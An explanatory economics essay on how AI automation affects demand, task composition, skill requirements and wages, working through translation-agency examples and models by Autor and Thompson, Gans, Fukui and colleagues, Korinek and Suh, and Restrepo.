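An agency that wants to know how much more its clients would buy can start as Dupuit did, by listing the uses they have for a translation and what each is worth to them. Suppose clients now order 1,000 contracts and advertisements a month at $80. At $20.50 they would add 600 product manuals and 900 staff newsletters, for a total of 2,500 documents. The elasticity over the whole fall is

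*ε* = log(*Q*₁/*Q*₀) / log(*P*₀/*P*₁)

which comes to about 0.67. The 2,500 documents would need 1,250 hours of checking, well short of the original 2,000.

Clients may not do what they say, so a trial with real prices is better. The agency could offer a discount to a random half of its clients and compare their orders with the other half's over several months. But some of the extra orders would be work taken from rivals, which the agency wouldn't gain if every agency cut its price. If 10% off brings in 30% more orders, and five sixths of the increase comes from other agencies, the elasticity for the whole market is about 0.5, not 3.

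Past data can also make it look as if higher prices increase use. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compared what different tasks cost businesses in fees for Anthropic's models with how often businesses used the models for them. Tasks that cost 1% more had 3% more use, presumably because they were also more valuable. Among tasks with similar characteristics, those that cost 1% more had 0.29% less use.

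The 0.29 elasticity measures how use responds to the fee, which is only part of the full cost of the finished job. If fees made up a tenth of that cost, a 1% higher fee would raise it by only 0.1%, so the same 0.29% drop in use would imply an elasticity of about 2.9 for the finished job.

A good estimate of elasticity at today's price can still give a terrible forecast for a very large price fall. Suppose a trial shows an elasticity of 1.5 at $80. If it stays at 1.5 all the way down to $20.50, clients buy 7,709 documents and the work takes 3,854 hours, nearly double the old amount. But if demand is a straight line with the same elasticity at $80, clients buy only 2,116 documents, and hours fall to 1,058. Even if translations were free, they would take no more than 2,500 documents. A forecaster can't distinguish these two cases by testing small price changes around $80, and so has to ask what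 people would do with the additional documents and who would have time to read them.

Forecasters also often treat growth in output as growth in paid work. A 60% rise in app releases increases the total hours people spend making apps only if the hours per app fall by less than 37.5%. Even then, the extra hours may be unpaid. An app that a hobbyist builds over a weekend with a coding agent counts as a new release but adds nothing to a programmer's income.

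## Finding which tasks are left for people and how skilled they are

In the translation example, a document that costs $20.50 still takes half an hour of human work. That work might require knowledge of contract law in two countries, or only the ability to spot a missing page, which many more people have. To judge what the work is worth, we need to know which tasks remain, how much the result depends on them, and who can do them.

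### How the rest of a job can gain value

One explanation is Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s using live music. Performing a string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it did when the piece was written. Suppose a violinist and a factory worker both earn $20 an hour, and the factory worker makes one chair an hour. New machines double that to two chairs, and factories competing for workers raise pay to $40. The labour in a chair still costs $20. But the quartet must now pay $40 as well, or its players will leave for the factory, so the four players' combined pay for a two-hour concert rises from $160 to $320 for the same performance.

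The violinist gets a raise only because the factory still needs workers. If the new machines ran by themselves, the quartet would have no rival employer to outbid, and some former factory workers might look for jobs in music. So Baumol's mechanism raises pay for work that AI cannot do only while other employers compete for the same people.

A different mechanism operates inside a single job. In 1986 the failure of one rubber seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer later named a model after it, in which one badly done step can ruin the whole product. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. The value of the output is the quality of every task multiplied together:

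*Y* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

The quality of a task done by hand is *a* times the hours spent on it, where *a* is the worker's productivity. A machine does a task at a fixed quality *θ* and uses none of the worker's time. If it takes over *k* of the *n* tasks, the worker spreads all *h* hours over the others, and output becomes

*Y* = *θ*^*k* × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

In a simple example, a job has four tasks, and the quality of each equals its share of the worker's time. The worker at first spends a quarter of the time on each task, so each has a quality of 0.25. The machine then takes over some of the tasks at the same quality.

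| Tasks the machine does | Quality of each human task | Output | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0039 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.0093 | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.0156 | 4 times |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.0156 | 4 times |
| 4 | none left | 0.0039 | 1 |

With two tasks automated, the quality of the other two doubles and output quadruples, even though the machine is no better than the worker was. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Output would rise even with a worse machine, as long as its quality was above 0.125, half the worker's quality before automation. The last row shows that replacing the person in the fourth task cuts output to a quarter.

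The fourfold gain depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that doubling the time doubles the quality, which is rarely true of proofreading. If quality rose only with the square root of time, output would double instead of quadrupling. The second is that the worker keeps the time the machine frees. In the translation example, the agency now pays for only half an hour per document instead of two hours. The translator could spend the other hour and a half asking the client about ambiguous sentences and polishing the style, but that would cost $60 at the old rate. A company might pay that for an advertisement, but probably not for a routine document.

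When one task is automated, workers seem to put more effort into the tasks they keep. *Automation Enables Specialization* supports this with a field experiment in which supermarket cashiers, who normally scan goods and take payment, rotated between different designs of the job. Cashiers who scanned faster were slower at taking payment, as if one task used up effort needed for the other. Scanning groceries is simple work, though, so this is evidence about effort and not about skill.

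### Whether the easy or the hard tasks disappear

An essential task can pay badly if almost anyone can do it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both keep people from colliding, but most adults could learn the guard's job quickly, while few can do the controller's. Autor and Thompson (2024), in *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, put median pay in the United States at $36,370 a year for crossing guards and $137,380 for air traffic controllers.

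David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT model this in *Expertise* (2025). They rank tasks by the expertise they require, and assume that a worker can do every task up to some level and none above it. In their model, an occupation combines easy and hard tasks, and each worker in it has to do all the tasks that no machine does, so only people who can do the hardest remaining task can enter.

Suppose translating a contract involves formatting the file, translating the ordinary text, and judging whether the legal terms mean the same thing in both countries. In a town of 10,000 adults, everyone can format a file, 200 can also translate, and 20 of those can judge the legal terms.

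| Tasks the machine takes over | Hardest task left | People qualified |
|---|---|---|
| None | Judging legal terms | 20 |
| Formatting and translating | Judging legal terms | 20 |
| Formatting and judging legal terms | Translating | 200 |
| Translating and judging legal terms | Formatting | 10,000 |

When a machine does the hard tasks in a job, the barrier to entry disappears, so more people can do the job, employment in it rises and pay falls. If the machine does the easy tasks instead, the people who remain spend the whole day on work that few others can do, so they produce more and earn more.

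Autor and Thompson also say that removing easy tasks shrinks the pool of qualified workers, but the second row of the table does not show this. Under a strict reading of the model, the pool stays at 20, and employment falls only relative to jobs that have become easier. In a real agency the pool probably does shrink, because someone weak on legal terms can no longer earn a living by doing most of the formatting.

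The same task can be hard for one occupation and easy for another. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of proofreading, which is a minor chore for a professor but skilled work for an editorial assistant. Similarly, Autor and Thompson expect AI that writes code to take over the dull parts of a senior engineer's job, which should raise the engineer's pay, but to replace the skill that junior engineers were hired for.

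### Measuring expertise from the words in a job description

To test the model, Autor and Thompson estimated the expertise required for thousands of tasks from the wording of official job descriptions. They reasoned that specialists invent short words for things outsiders seldom discuss. An economist can say "elasticity" to another economist, for example, but needs a whole sentence to explain it to an outsider. A task described in such words therefore probably requires a specialist.

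Each word's expertise score depends on how rare the word is and how narrowly people use it. "Luminance" is almost a thousand times rarer than "color" and appears mostly in technical writing, so it counts as expert. "Pernicious" is also rare, but people use it in many fields, from law to literature, which lowers its score. A task's score is the average score of the words in its description, and an occupation's score is the average score of its tasks.

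The method makes some strange mistakes. Dental assistants score well above computer scientists, who earned more than twice as much. Executives score low because their job descriptions use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Still, across 303 American occupations, those that scored one standard deviation higher in expertise paid on average about 16% more in 1980 and 31% more in 2018. (One standard deviation is a little less than the gap between proofreaders and electricians.) Much of the pay difference remained when Autor and Thompson compared occupations whose workers had similar education.

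They then used a language model to match task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 by meaning and find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. File clerks, for example, stopped punching data onto cards and started typing it into computers. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, its hourly pay tended to rise by about 18%. A rise of only a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with about 5% lower employment. Separately, employment and pay both rose in occupations that gained tasks.

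Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but left them with different kinds of tasks. Accounting clerks no longer did basic bookkeeping but still solved problems, such as working out why two sets of accounts disagree. Inventory clerks were left with counting and stocking once computers handled the calculations and record-keeping.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
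|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Their hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks employed | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Multiplying the number of workers by their hourly pay, and assuming hours per worker stayed the same, suggests that employers spent about 5% less on accounting clerks in 2018 than in 1980. They spent well over twice as much on inventory clerks, even though only the inventory clerks' hourly pay fell.

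The fall in inventory clerks' pay is strong evidence for the model. Online shopping must have increased demand for these clerks, which would normally raise their pay, so the fall suggests that the number of people able to do the job grew even faster. The evidence from accounting clerks is more ambiguous. Autor and Thompson admit that companies may have had as much accounting as they wanted. If employers then dismissed the least skilled clerks first, average pay would rise without anyone getting a raise, just as the average website price rose in the earlier example when buyers of simple sites left. Autor and Thompson could not separate raises for existing workers from changes in who held the jobs.

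On its own, the change in expertise explains only about 4% of the variation in pay growth across occupations and about 2% of the variation in employment growth. In a stricter test, Autor and Thompson predicted each occupation's change in expertise from the routine tasks it had in 1977. The prediction worked for pay, but it worked for employment only after they dropped four occupations that had nearly vanished, including telephone operators. Their model doesn't cover such cases because it assumes that every job keeps some task that only people can do.

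### Taxi drivers

London taxi drivers spend several years memorising around 25,000 streets for a required test called the Knowledge. Satellite navigation now gives anyone with a phone a good route. In Autor and Thompson's terms, the machine now does the expert task and people are left with the driving, which most adults can already do. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) notes that Ajay Agrawal and colleagues use GPS-assisted Uber driving as an example of technology opening skilled work to people with less training.

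Earnings changed as the model predicts. Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey compared American cities before and after Uber arrived, which happened in different years in different cities. They found that the earnings of drivers at conventional taxi firms fell by about 10% relative to cities Uber had not yet entered, while the number of conventional taxi jobs did not fall. Counting Uber's drivers, more people were driving passengers, and each earned less.

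Navigation is only part of the explanation. Many American cities limited the number of taxi licences, and Uber let drivers work without one. Its app also found customers for them. The legal barrier and the skill barrier fell at about the same time, so we cannot tell how much of the 10% is due to each.

In a Japanese study, Kyogo Kanazawa and colleagues come closer to isolating skill by studying taxi drivers who used an AI tool and stayed in the same regulated job. The tool suggested routes where customers were likely to be waiting. It reduced the time that less skilled drivers spent cruising empty but did not help the best drivers, who presumably already knew the good streets. The productivity gap between the two groups narrowed by 14%. The study measured productivity, so it doesn't show what happened to the best drivers' pay.

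### A test on AI in 39 countries

Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey applied the expertise model to AI, using hundreds of millions of job advertisements from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Job postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations where AI could do many of the tasks, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Pay fell where AI could do the skilled tasks, as with junior software engineers, but rose where it could do the less skilled ones. A human resources specialist, for example, can leave paperwork to AI and concentrate on disputes between employees.

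Klein Teeselink described this as early evidence in an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. The comparison is between jobs with the same number of exposed tasks (those AI could do or greatly speed up), so the number alone cannot explain the difference in pay. Steele and Cruz describe the pay gains as slight for jobs whose easier tasks were exposed.

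The results on employment do not fit Autor and Thompson's model, which predicts that a job will employ more people when it loses its hard tasks. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a critique of such measures, summarises Klein Teeselink and Carey as finding job losses only where AI lowered the expertise required. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports a similar pattern. It classes 22% of advertised jobs as "professionalised", because AI does the basic work, and says they are thriving. Another 52% are "democratised", because AI does the complex work, and are falling behind. PwC bases its measure of expertise on Klein Teeselink and Carey's, so its results do not independently confirm theirs. The drop in junior hiring at companies that bought GitHub Copilot is separate evidence and is consistent with these findings.

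One possible reason is that demand grows too little. Autor and Thompson assume that the elasticity of demand for each occupation's output is above 1. If clients want only a little more code or a few more reports, opening the job to newcomers will lower pay without creating vacancies. Another possible reason is that people need time to move into a job that has become easier, and the inventory clerks had 38 years to do so. Employers may also be delaying hiring until they know how many people they will need, which is how Klein Teeselink interprets a similar slowdown in Britain.

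It is also unclear how much of this AI caused. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that these jobs were getting worse before ChatGPT was released. Steele and Cruz cite research that attributes much of the fall in entry-level hiring to remote work, because new staff are harder to train at a distance. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the same jobs that AI can help with. The study also measures what AI could do, not what employers used it for. The finding on pay is harder to attribute to other causes, because a general slump in office work would not obviously favour jobs whose easy tasks were exposed to AI. But it could if the jobs whose hard tasks were exposed were concentrated in software, which was shrinking after 2022 for other reasons.

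The weakest finding is that postings fell more in countries with strict employment protection. It is only suggestive because it rests on a comparison of just 39 countries.

### The mistake of counting exposed tasks

Many forecasts start with an exposure score, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. In the best-known version, by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, a task is exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. They estimated that about 19% of American workers could see half or more of their tasks affected. These figures don't measure the share of work or jobs that will disappear, though people often read them that way.

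In the contract translators' table, the machine does two of the three tasks in every row but the first, so the exposure score is 67% each time. But the number of people who can do the remaining task is 20, 200 or 10,000, depending on the row. A forecaster with only the score would wrongly predict the same outcome for all three jobs.

An average across many jobs hides the same difference. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) finds that pay fell by 4.9% in American occupations near the top of the exposure ranking compared with those near the bottom, with no detectable change in employment. This is a useful estimate of the overall effect, but it doesn't predict how much an accountant's pay will change.

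The number of tasks in a job also matters. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in Imas's newsletter, compares a management consultant with a long-distance truck driver. The consultant has a high exposure score but seven or eight different tasks, and a person still has to do the ones that AI cannot. The driver has a lower score but really only one task, so little of the job is left if a machine learns to drive safely.

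The order of the tasks also affects what a company automates. Suppose AI can do two of the four steps in a report, saving eight minutes on each, and a person needs five minutes to check the work whenever it comes back from the machine. If the two steps are next to each other, the company needs one check and saves 11 minutes. If a human step separates them, it needs two checks and saves only six. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that in practice the steps AI performs tend to come in unbroken runs, and that jobs where the steps AI could do are scattered use it for fewer of them.

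Narayanan, whom Willison quoted in 2025, raises a more basic objection, that a job may be more than any list of its tasks. Radiologists had adopted AI enthusiastically and their numbers were still growing, although Narayanan knew of no specific task at which they outperformed AI. Few people would say that a list of tasks fully describes their own job, but it seems easy to write one for someone else's. The objection is a good reason to distrust an outsider's list. It does not show that tasks are irrelevant, because the missing part of the radiologist's job may consist of tasks that nobody had thought to write down.

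### When employers redraw the job

In Autor and Thompson's model, each worker does every task in the bundle, but employers can split the bundle up. In the translation example, suppose 10 minutes of each half-hour check go on legal terms and the other 20 on names, numbers and layout. If one person has to do the whole check, 1,000 documents a month need 500 hours from people who understand the law, or about three full-time experts. If the agency splits the check in two, one expert can handle the legal terms for every document, and two people without legal training can do the rest. Two of the three experts lose their work, even though the legal terms are as hard to check as before.

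Splitting a job has drawbacks. The person checking the numbers may not notice that a wrong date makes a clause unenforceable, and the expert still has to read enough of the contract to understand each term. Autor and Thompson give the example of travel receipts, which professionals file themselves because only the traveller knows what each expense was for. Any AI tool that passes this background knowledge from one worker to another makes jobs easier to split. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that such a tool can change how tasks are divided among jobs even if it automates none of them.

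Employers can also combine the remaining tasks into a broader job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a hospital where AI starts to read the scans. Before, a radiologist read images and advised other doctors, while a technician looked after the software. The hospital could now have one person advise doctors and supervise the AI, or keep two specialists. The broader job rewards a doctor who is fairly good at both tasks, while the specialist jobs reward people who are excellent at one. A study that holds the old job titles fixed will miss much of this reorganization.

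Gans finds that if the market price of each skill stays the same, a worker's pay depends on the most expert task in the redrawn job. A clerk who takes on one difficult task can therefore gain more than a clerk who takes on five easy ones. Rules that forbid splitting a job can protect the senior worker but harm the junior. Suppose a junior translates each contract and a senior colleague reviews it, and a machine then takes over the translating. The junior could do the simpler half of the review, but if the rules reserve all of it for the senior, the junior has nothing left to do.

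### When the machine reaches the last task

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would spend their time on the other 10% and become far more productive. Gans quotes the remark and agrees that this can happen. It depends on AI not doing the remaining 10% as well.

In the four-task example, the value of the last human task changes as the machine improves. Suppose the machine does three tasks and a person does the fourth with a quality of 1. The employer could instead let the machine do all four.

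| Quality of the machine's work | Output with a person on the last task | Output with the machine alone | What the person adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 0.75 | 0.422 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.073 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

At first, a better machine makes the person more valuable, because their good work on the last task is no longer wasted on a poor product. The value the person adds peaks when the machine's quality reaches 0.75, then falls to zero. A person whose value had risen ninefold before the peak could not have predicted the fall from that rise.

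The employer also has more reason to automate the last task than any earlier one. In an example from the essay in Imas's newsletter, automating a task costs $10 million, and a company has 100 workers who each cost $80,000 a year. If the task is one of 20 equal ones, automating it saves at most $400,000 a year and takes at least 25 years to pay off. If it is the only task left and all 100 people are still doing it, automating it saves $8 million a year and pays off in 15 months. A commenter on the essay concluded that such workers would become more valuable and then suddenly lose their value.

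Autor and Thompson point to chess and Go, where teams of a person and a computer briefly played better than either alone. The computers kept improving, and soon a human partner no longer helped. For taxi drivers, the last task left is driving. Klein Teeselink, who was sceptical of self-driving cars ten years ago, now thinks that within the next ten years it may become unethical to let people drive taxis.

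## Working out the pay of those who remain

So far, the person who checks a machine translation has earned $40 an hour, the same as a translator. That wage can last only if nobody willing to work for less can do the checking. Suppose a new version of the software explains each legal term and marks the sentences it may have got wrong, so that anyone who reads both languages well can check a document in half an hour. Many such people earn $20 an hour in other jobs and will check translations for the same pay. The full cost of a document then drops from $20.50 to $10.50, of which $10 goes to the checker.

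The table assumes that competition brings the price down to the full cost and that the elasticity of demand is 1.

| Per month | Before the machine | Checkers earn $40 an hour | Checkers earn $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per document | $80 | $20.50 | $10.50 |
| Documents bought | 1,000 | 3,902 | 7,619 |
| Hours of human work | 2,000 | 1,951 | 3,810 |
| Total pay | $80,000 | $78,000 | $76,200 |
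| Full-time workers, roughly | 12 | 12 | 23 |

Total pay in the last column is only about 5% lower than before the machine, but it is now split among 23 people instead of 12, and hourly pay has halved.

Stronger demand would raise the checkers' total pay but would not restore the old wage. With an elasticity of 1.5, clients would buy about 21,000 documents and total pay would rise to $210,000. With an elasticity of 0.5, total pay would fall to $27,600. The checkers earn $20 an hour in both cases, because more people will take the job at that wage whenever an agency needs them.

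Suppose that only the twelve original translators can do the checking. Their 2,000 hours cover 4,000 documents, so the price settles where clients want that many. If the elasticity of demand is 1, that price is $20, and a checker earns $39 an hour after paying for the drafts. At 1.5, the price is $31.75 and a checker earns about $62.50 an hour. At 0.5, the price would have to fall to $5, leaving $9 an hour, and some of the twelve would take other jobs. The elasticity of demand therefore has a large effect on hourly pay when few people can do the work, and almost none when many newcomers can do it.

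### Who gains when a tool lets more people in

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology expertise-levelling if it lets less expert workers do tasks that used to require someone more expert. Their example is the pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood. Before it existed, one person drew the blood, a laboratory technician analysed it, and a doctor or nurse interpreted the result. Now a medical technician can do the whole task in moments.

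They distinguish expertise-levelling from automation, in which a machine takes over the task, and from tools that make workers or machines better at what they already do. A fifth category creates tasks that require new expertise, as fibre-optic cables did for electricians. They consider only this last category unambiguously good for workers. Expertise-levelling helps newcomers but makes the people already doing the work less scarce, unless those people can move to harder tasks. For example, a doctor who no longer interprets routine blood tests can spend the time on difficult diagnoses.

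Suppose that in the translation example exactly 23 people can now do the checking, including the twelve translators, and that the eleven newcomers used to earn $15 an hour. At a wage of $20, the newcomers together gain about $9,000 a month, and the translators lose $40,000 if they stay. Clients save $69,500 on the 1,000 documents they were already buying, and they also benefit from the extra ones. If hundreds of people earning $15 could do the checking, competition would push the wage down to $15 and the newcomers would gain nothing. Newcomers therefore do best when a tool lets some additional people do the work, but not everyone.

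Ride-hailing apps lowered taxi drivers' earnings and let a very large number of newcomers into the trade. The number of taxi and chauffeur drivers in the United States rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018. Acemoglu and colleagues do not class the apps as pro-worker, but they acknowledge that the newcomers now vastly outnumber the original drivers. They base that label on what happens to the value of expertise, so it can mislead when a technology gives many poorly paid people a slightly better job.

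A tool's design also affects who can compete. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay in the United States was $79,000 in 2024. The first gives step-by-step instructions that an untrained person can follow, so airlines have no reason to keep paying for a mechanic's training. The second suggests tests and repairs to trained mechanics, who still need their own judgement to use it, but it may hurt senior mechanics by helping juniors do some of the senior work. The third helps mechanics learn to maintain spacecraft, and it threatens almost nobody's pay because hardly anyone does that work yet. Any such tool can be judged by asking whether an untrained person would get nearly as much out of it as an expert.

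### When it no longer matters whom the employer hires

In the calculations above, pay falls because the work sells for less. An employer can also pay workers less than they add to its revenue, and economists call the gap a wage markdown. Suppose most agencies still need checkers at $40 an hour, so the market price stays at $20.50, but one agency has software that lets it employ checkers at $20 an hour. That agency earns $41 an hour from the two documents each checker finishes, or $40 after paying for the drafts. The checker receives $20, so the markdown is $20.

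In *The Commoditization of Labor* (Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2026), three economists explain how such gaps can grow when employers simplify jobs. A job in their model consists of many tasks, and its output is

*Y* = *z*^*s* × *ω*^(1 − *s*)

Here *z* is the quality of the firm's technology, *ω* (omega) is how well the worker suits the job, and *s* is the share of tasks the firm has standardised, from 0 to 1. Results depend on the firm's technology in standardised tasks and on the worker in all others. For instance, the quality of handmade coffee depends on the barista, but almost anyone can get the same cup from an automatic espresso machine.

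Suppose the firm's technology has a quality of 10, and two applicants have a fit of 8 and 2.

| Share of tasks standardised | Output of the better worker | Output of the worse worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

When the share of tasks standardised is 0.2, the firm loses two thirds of its output if it hires the wrong person, so it will wait for a good applicant and pay well to attract one. When the share is 0.8, it loses only a quarter. The higher share makes both workers more productive, but it also makes the better one much easier to replace. The firm benefits from standardising more tasks because its technology is good. With a technology of quality 1, doing so would reduce the output of both workers, which is why the firms with the best technology standardise most.

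Firms in the model advertise jobs at a promised level of pay, and better offers attract more applicants. When a firm and an applicant meet, they learn how well the applicant suits the job and decide whether to go ahead. A firm that is less particular fills its vacancies sooner, so an empty job is worth more to it. In simplified form, the model's pay formula is

*hourly pay* = (*A* − *v*) × *e* / (1 + *e*)

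*A* is what the average worker adds to revenue in an hour, *v* is what the vacant job is worth to the firm per hour, given that it can hire someone else, and *e* is the percentage by which hiring rises when the firm offers 1% more pay. If *A* is $40, *e* is 4 and *v* is zero, the worker earns $32 an hour. If standardisation raises *v* to $10 and nothing else changes, pay drops to $24 and the markdown doubles from $8 to $16. Standard models of employers' power over wages focus on *e*, which depends on how easily workers can go elsewhere. Fukui and colleagues add *v*, which depends on how easily the firm can replace them.

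Standardisation differs from automation because a person still does every task. In the translation example, drafting by machine is automation. A tool that shows the checker exactly where to look and what to compare is standardisation, because the document still takes half an hour of human work but it matters less who does it. Many AI tools probably do some of both. In the model, better technology can also raise pay. A firm that improves *z* without standardising more tasks pays more, because it loses more when a job is unfilled.

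### What the result depends on

The growing markdown depends on jobs being durable, meaning that they remain when the worker leaves. A café still has its counter and espresso machine after the barista quits. If the job disappeared with the worker, *v* would be zero. Fukui and colleagues find in an appendix that standardisation still lowers average pay in this case, because firms hire people who suit the job less well. But output per worker also falls, and workers receive a larger share of it.

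Creating a new job must also be expensive. Otherwise firms would keep opening vacancies until another one was worth nothing, which would again remove *v* from the formula.

Finally, the model predicts a fall in workers' share of output only if some firms, especially those with the best technology, standardise more than others. If all firms are identical and standardise equally, workers can replace their employer as easily as it can replace them. If McDonald's threatens to hire someone else, its workers can threaten to go to Burger King. Workers' share of output then stays the same however much firms standardise, and pay rises or falls in proportion to output. This may happen with AI, because rival agencies can often buy the same tool and so may standardise equally.

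Fukui and colleagues fitted the model to American firms in 1980 and then let firms pay to standardise more tasks. They set the cost so that the share of total employment at companies with at least 10,000 employees would rise by 4.3 percentage points, as it had by 2023. In the simulation, these companies raise the share of tasks they standardise from 0.5 to about 0.63. Their output per worker rises by more than 25% while the wages they pay fall by about 8%, so pay per unit of output falls by roughly a quarter.

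The simulation also reproduces part of a puzzling fall in the pay premium at large companies. The largest American companies paid almost 60% more than small firms in the 1980s, but only about 20% more in the 2010s. In the simulation, the premium falls from over 50% to about 30%. If large companies had grown only because their technology improved, the premium would have risen in the model. Large companies also spend less on each hire, as the model predicts. In two surveys of a personnel managers' association, the typical cost per hire at companies with more than 5,000 employees was about a third of that at companies with fewer than 100. However, the association did not select a representative sample, and large companies could spend less per hire simply because they hire so many people.

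The economist Seula Kim, who discussed the model at a conference in May 2026, said that direct evidence on standardisation would strengthen the case for it. In *Discussion of "The Commoditization of Labor"* (Kim, 2026), she suggests that better working conditions or closer monitoring of staff could also explain why large companies' pay premium shrank. She would like to know whether the premium shrank most for routine workers, and whether markdowns grew most where firms standardised most. Without such evidence, the model shows only that commoditisation could have caused the change.

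Kim also objects that workers in the model never quit for a better job or learn on the job. Simplified work may increase turnover, and the cost of replacing people would reduce the employer's gain. Even within the model, workers also benefit in one way, since standardised jobs are easier to get. But if those jobs teach people less, the damage to their careers could be larger than the cut in their current pay. The simulation covers decades of change that mostly preceded generative AI, so freelance marketplaces such as Upwork are a better place to look for the effect of AI itself.

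### Pay when machines can do every task

A translator whose pay falls can look for work that machines cannot do. If machines eventually learn every task, that option disappears. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this by ranking tasks according to how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines first take over the tasks that need the least computing, and workers move to the ones that remain. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another.

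With one of the values they use for how poorly tasks substitute, their equations reduce to

*Y* = 1 / (*F*²/*K* + (1 − *F*)²)

*pay* = *Y*² × (1 − *F*)²

*Y* is output per worker, *F* is the share of tasks that machines can do, and *K* is the number of machines per worker. These equations hold until *F* reaches *K*/(1 + *K*). The table gives the results for ten machines per worker, with output and pay both starting at 1.

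| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Pay | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, automation raises workers' pay, because they can concentrate on the tasks that limit overall output. Once machines can do more than about 70% of tasks, workers crowd into the few that remain and pay falls. It returns to its original level when machines can do 91% of tasks.

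More machines can delay the fall in pay. With 100 machines per worker instead of ten, pay at 90% automation would be about 30 instead of 1.2, because each worker would have much more machine output to complete. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment in machines. But once machines can do every task, pay returns to 1 however many machines there are.

They simulate four versions of this race.

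| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year but never reaches zero | Rises roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rises slightly, then collapses before the 20 years are over |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | Collapses after about three years |
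| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never the hardest | Collapses, then starts to recover around the ninth year |

The figures of 20 and five years come from a guess about AGI that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023, so the table illustrates the model and does not forecast dates. In the last scenario, pay collapses even though people never run out of work that only they can do, which is a good reason not to judge too early.

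### Restrepo's more hopeful result

Pascual Restrepo reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion about pay. In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), machines can do any job given enough computing, but computing is always limited. A worker is therefore worth the computing that an employer would otherwise have to use. In the long run, if every kind of work is essential to growth, total output is

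*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the economy's computing, *H* is the computing that would replace all human work, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing. Suppose *H* is 100 units and each unit produces $1 billion of output. If the economy has another 100 units of computing, workers earn $100 billion, or half of all income. If it has 9,900 units, workers still earn $100 billion, but that is now 1% of income. Their pay has not fallen, yet nearly all the growth has gone to the owners of computers.

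Some work may never be automated. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality, without which the economy could still grow. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though some people still do it too. Some supplementary work may stay with people because the computing power is more valuable elsewhere. These remaining jobs won't pay well relative to the rest of the economy, because employers would automate them if the pay rose above the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker.

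Restrepo nevertheless argues that average pay ends up at least as high as it was before AI. If a group of workers left the AI economy and went back to producing everything as before, they would earn their old wages, so employers must offer at least that much on average to keep them. This can hold even if computing is very cheap. If a machine could check a translation for $2, a person who checks two an hour could earn no more than $4 an hour. That would be dreadful if only translation had become cheap, but if machines also made food, clothes and houses for very little, $4 might buy more than $40 does now.

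This is a result about the average. Someone whose skill takes little computing to replace can still end up poorer.

### Why the two models seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from where the comparison starts. Restrepo compares the final economy with one that has no computing at all. Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which machines already do about 61% of tasks and the scarcity of labour has pushed up pay. In the table for ten machines per worker, pay is 1 at the beginning and the end, which is consistent with Restrepo's claim that pay will not be lower than before automation. But pay peaks at 4.7 in between, so a worker earning that much loses almost four fifths of it by the end.

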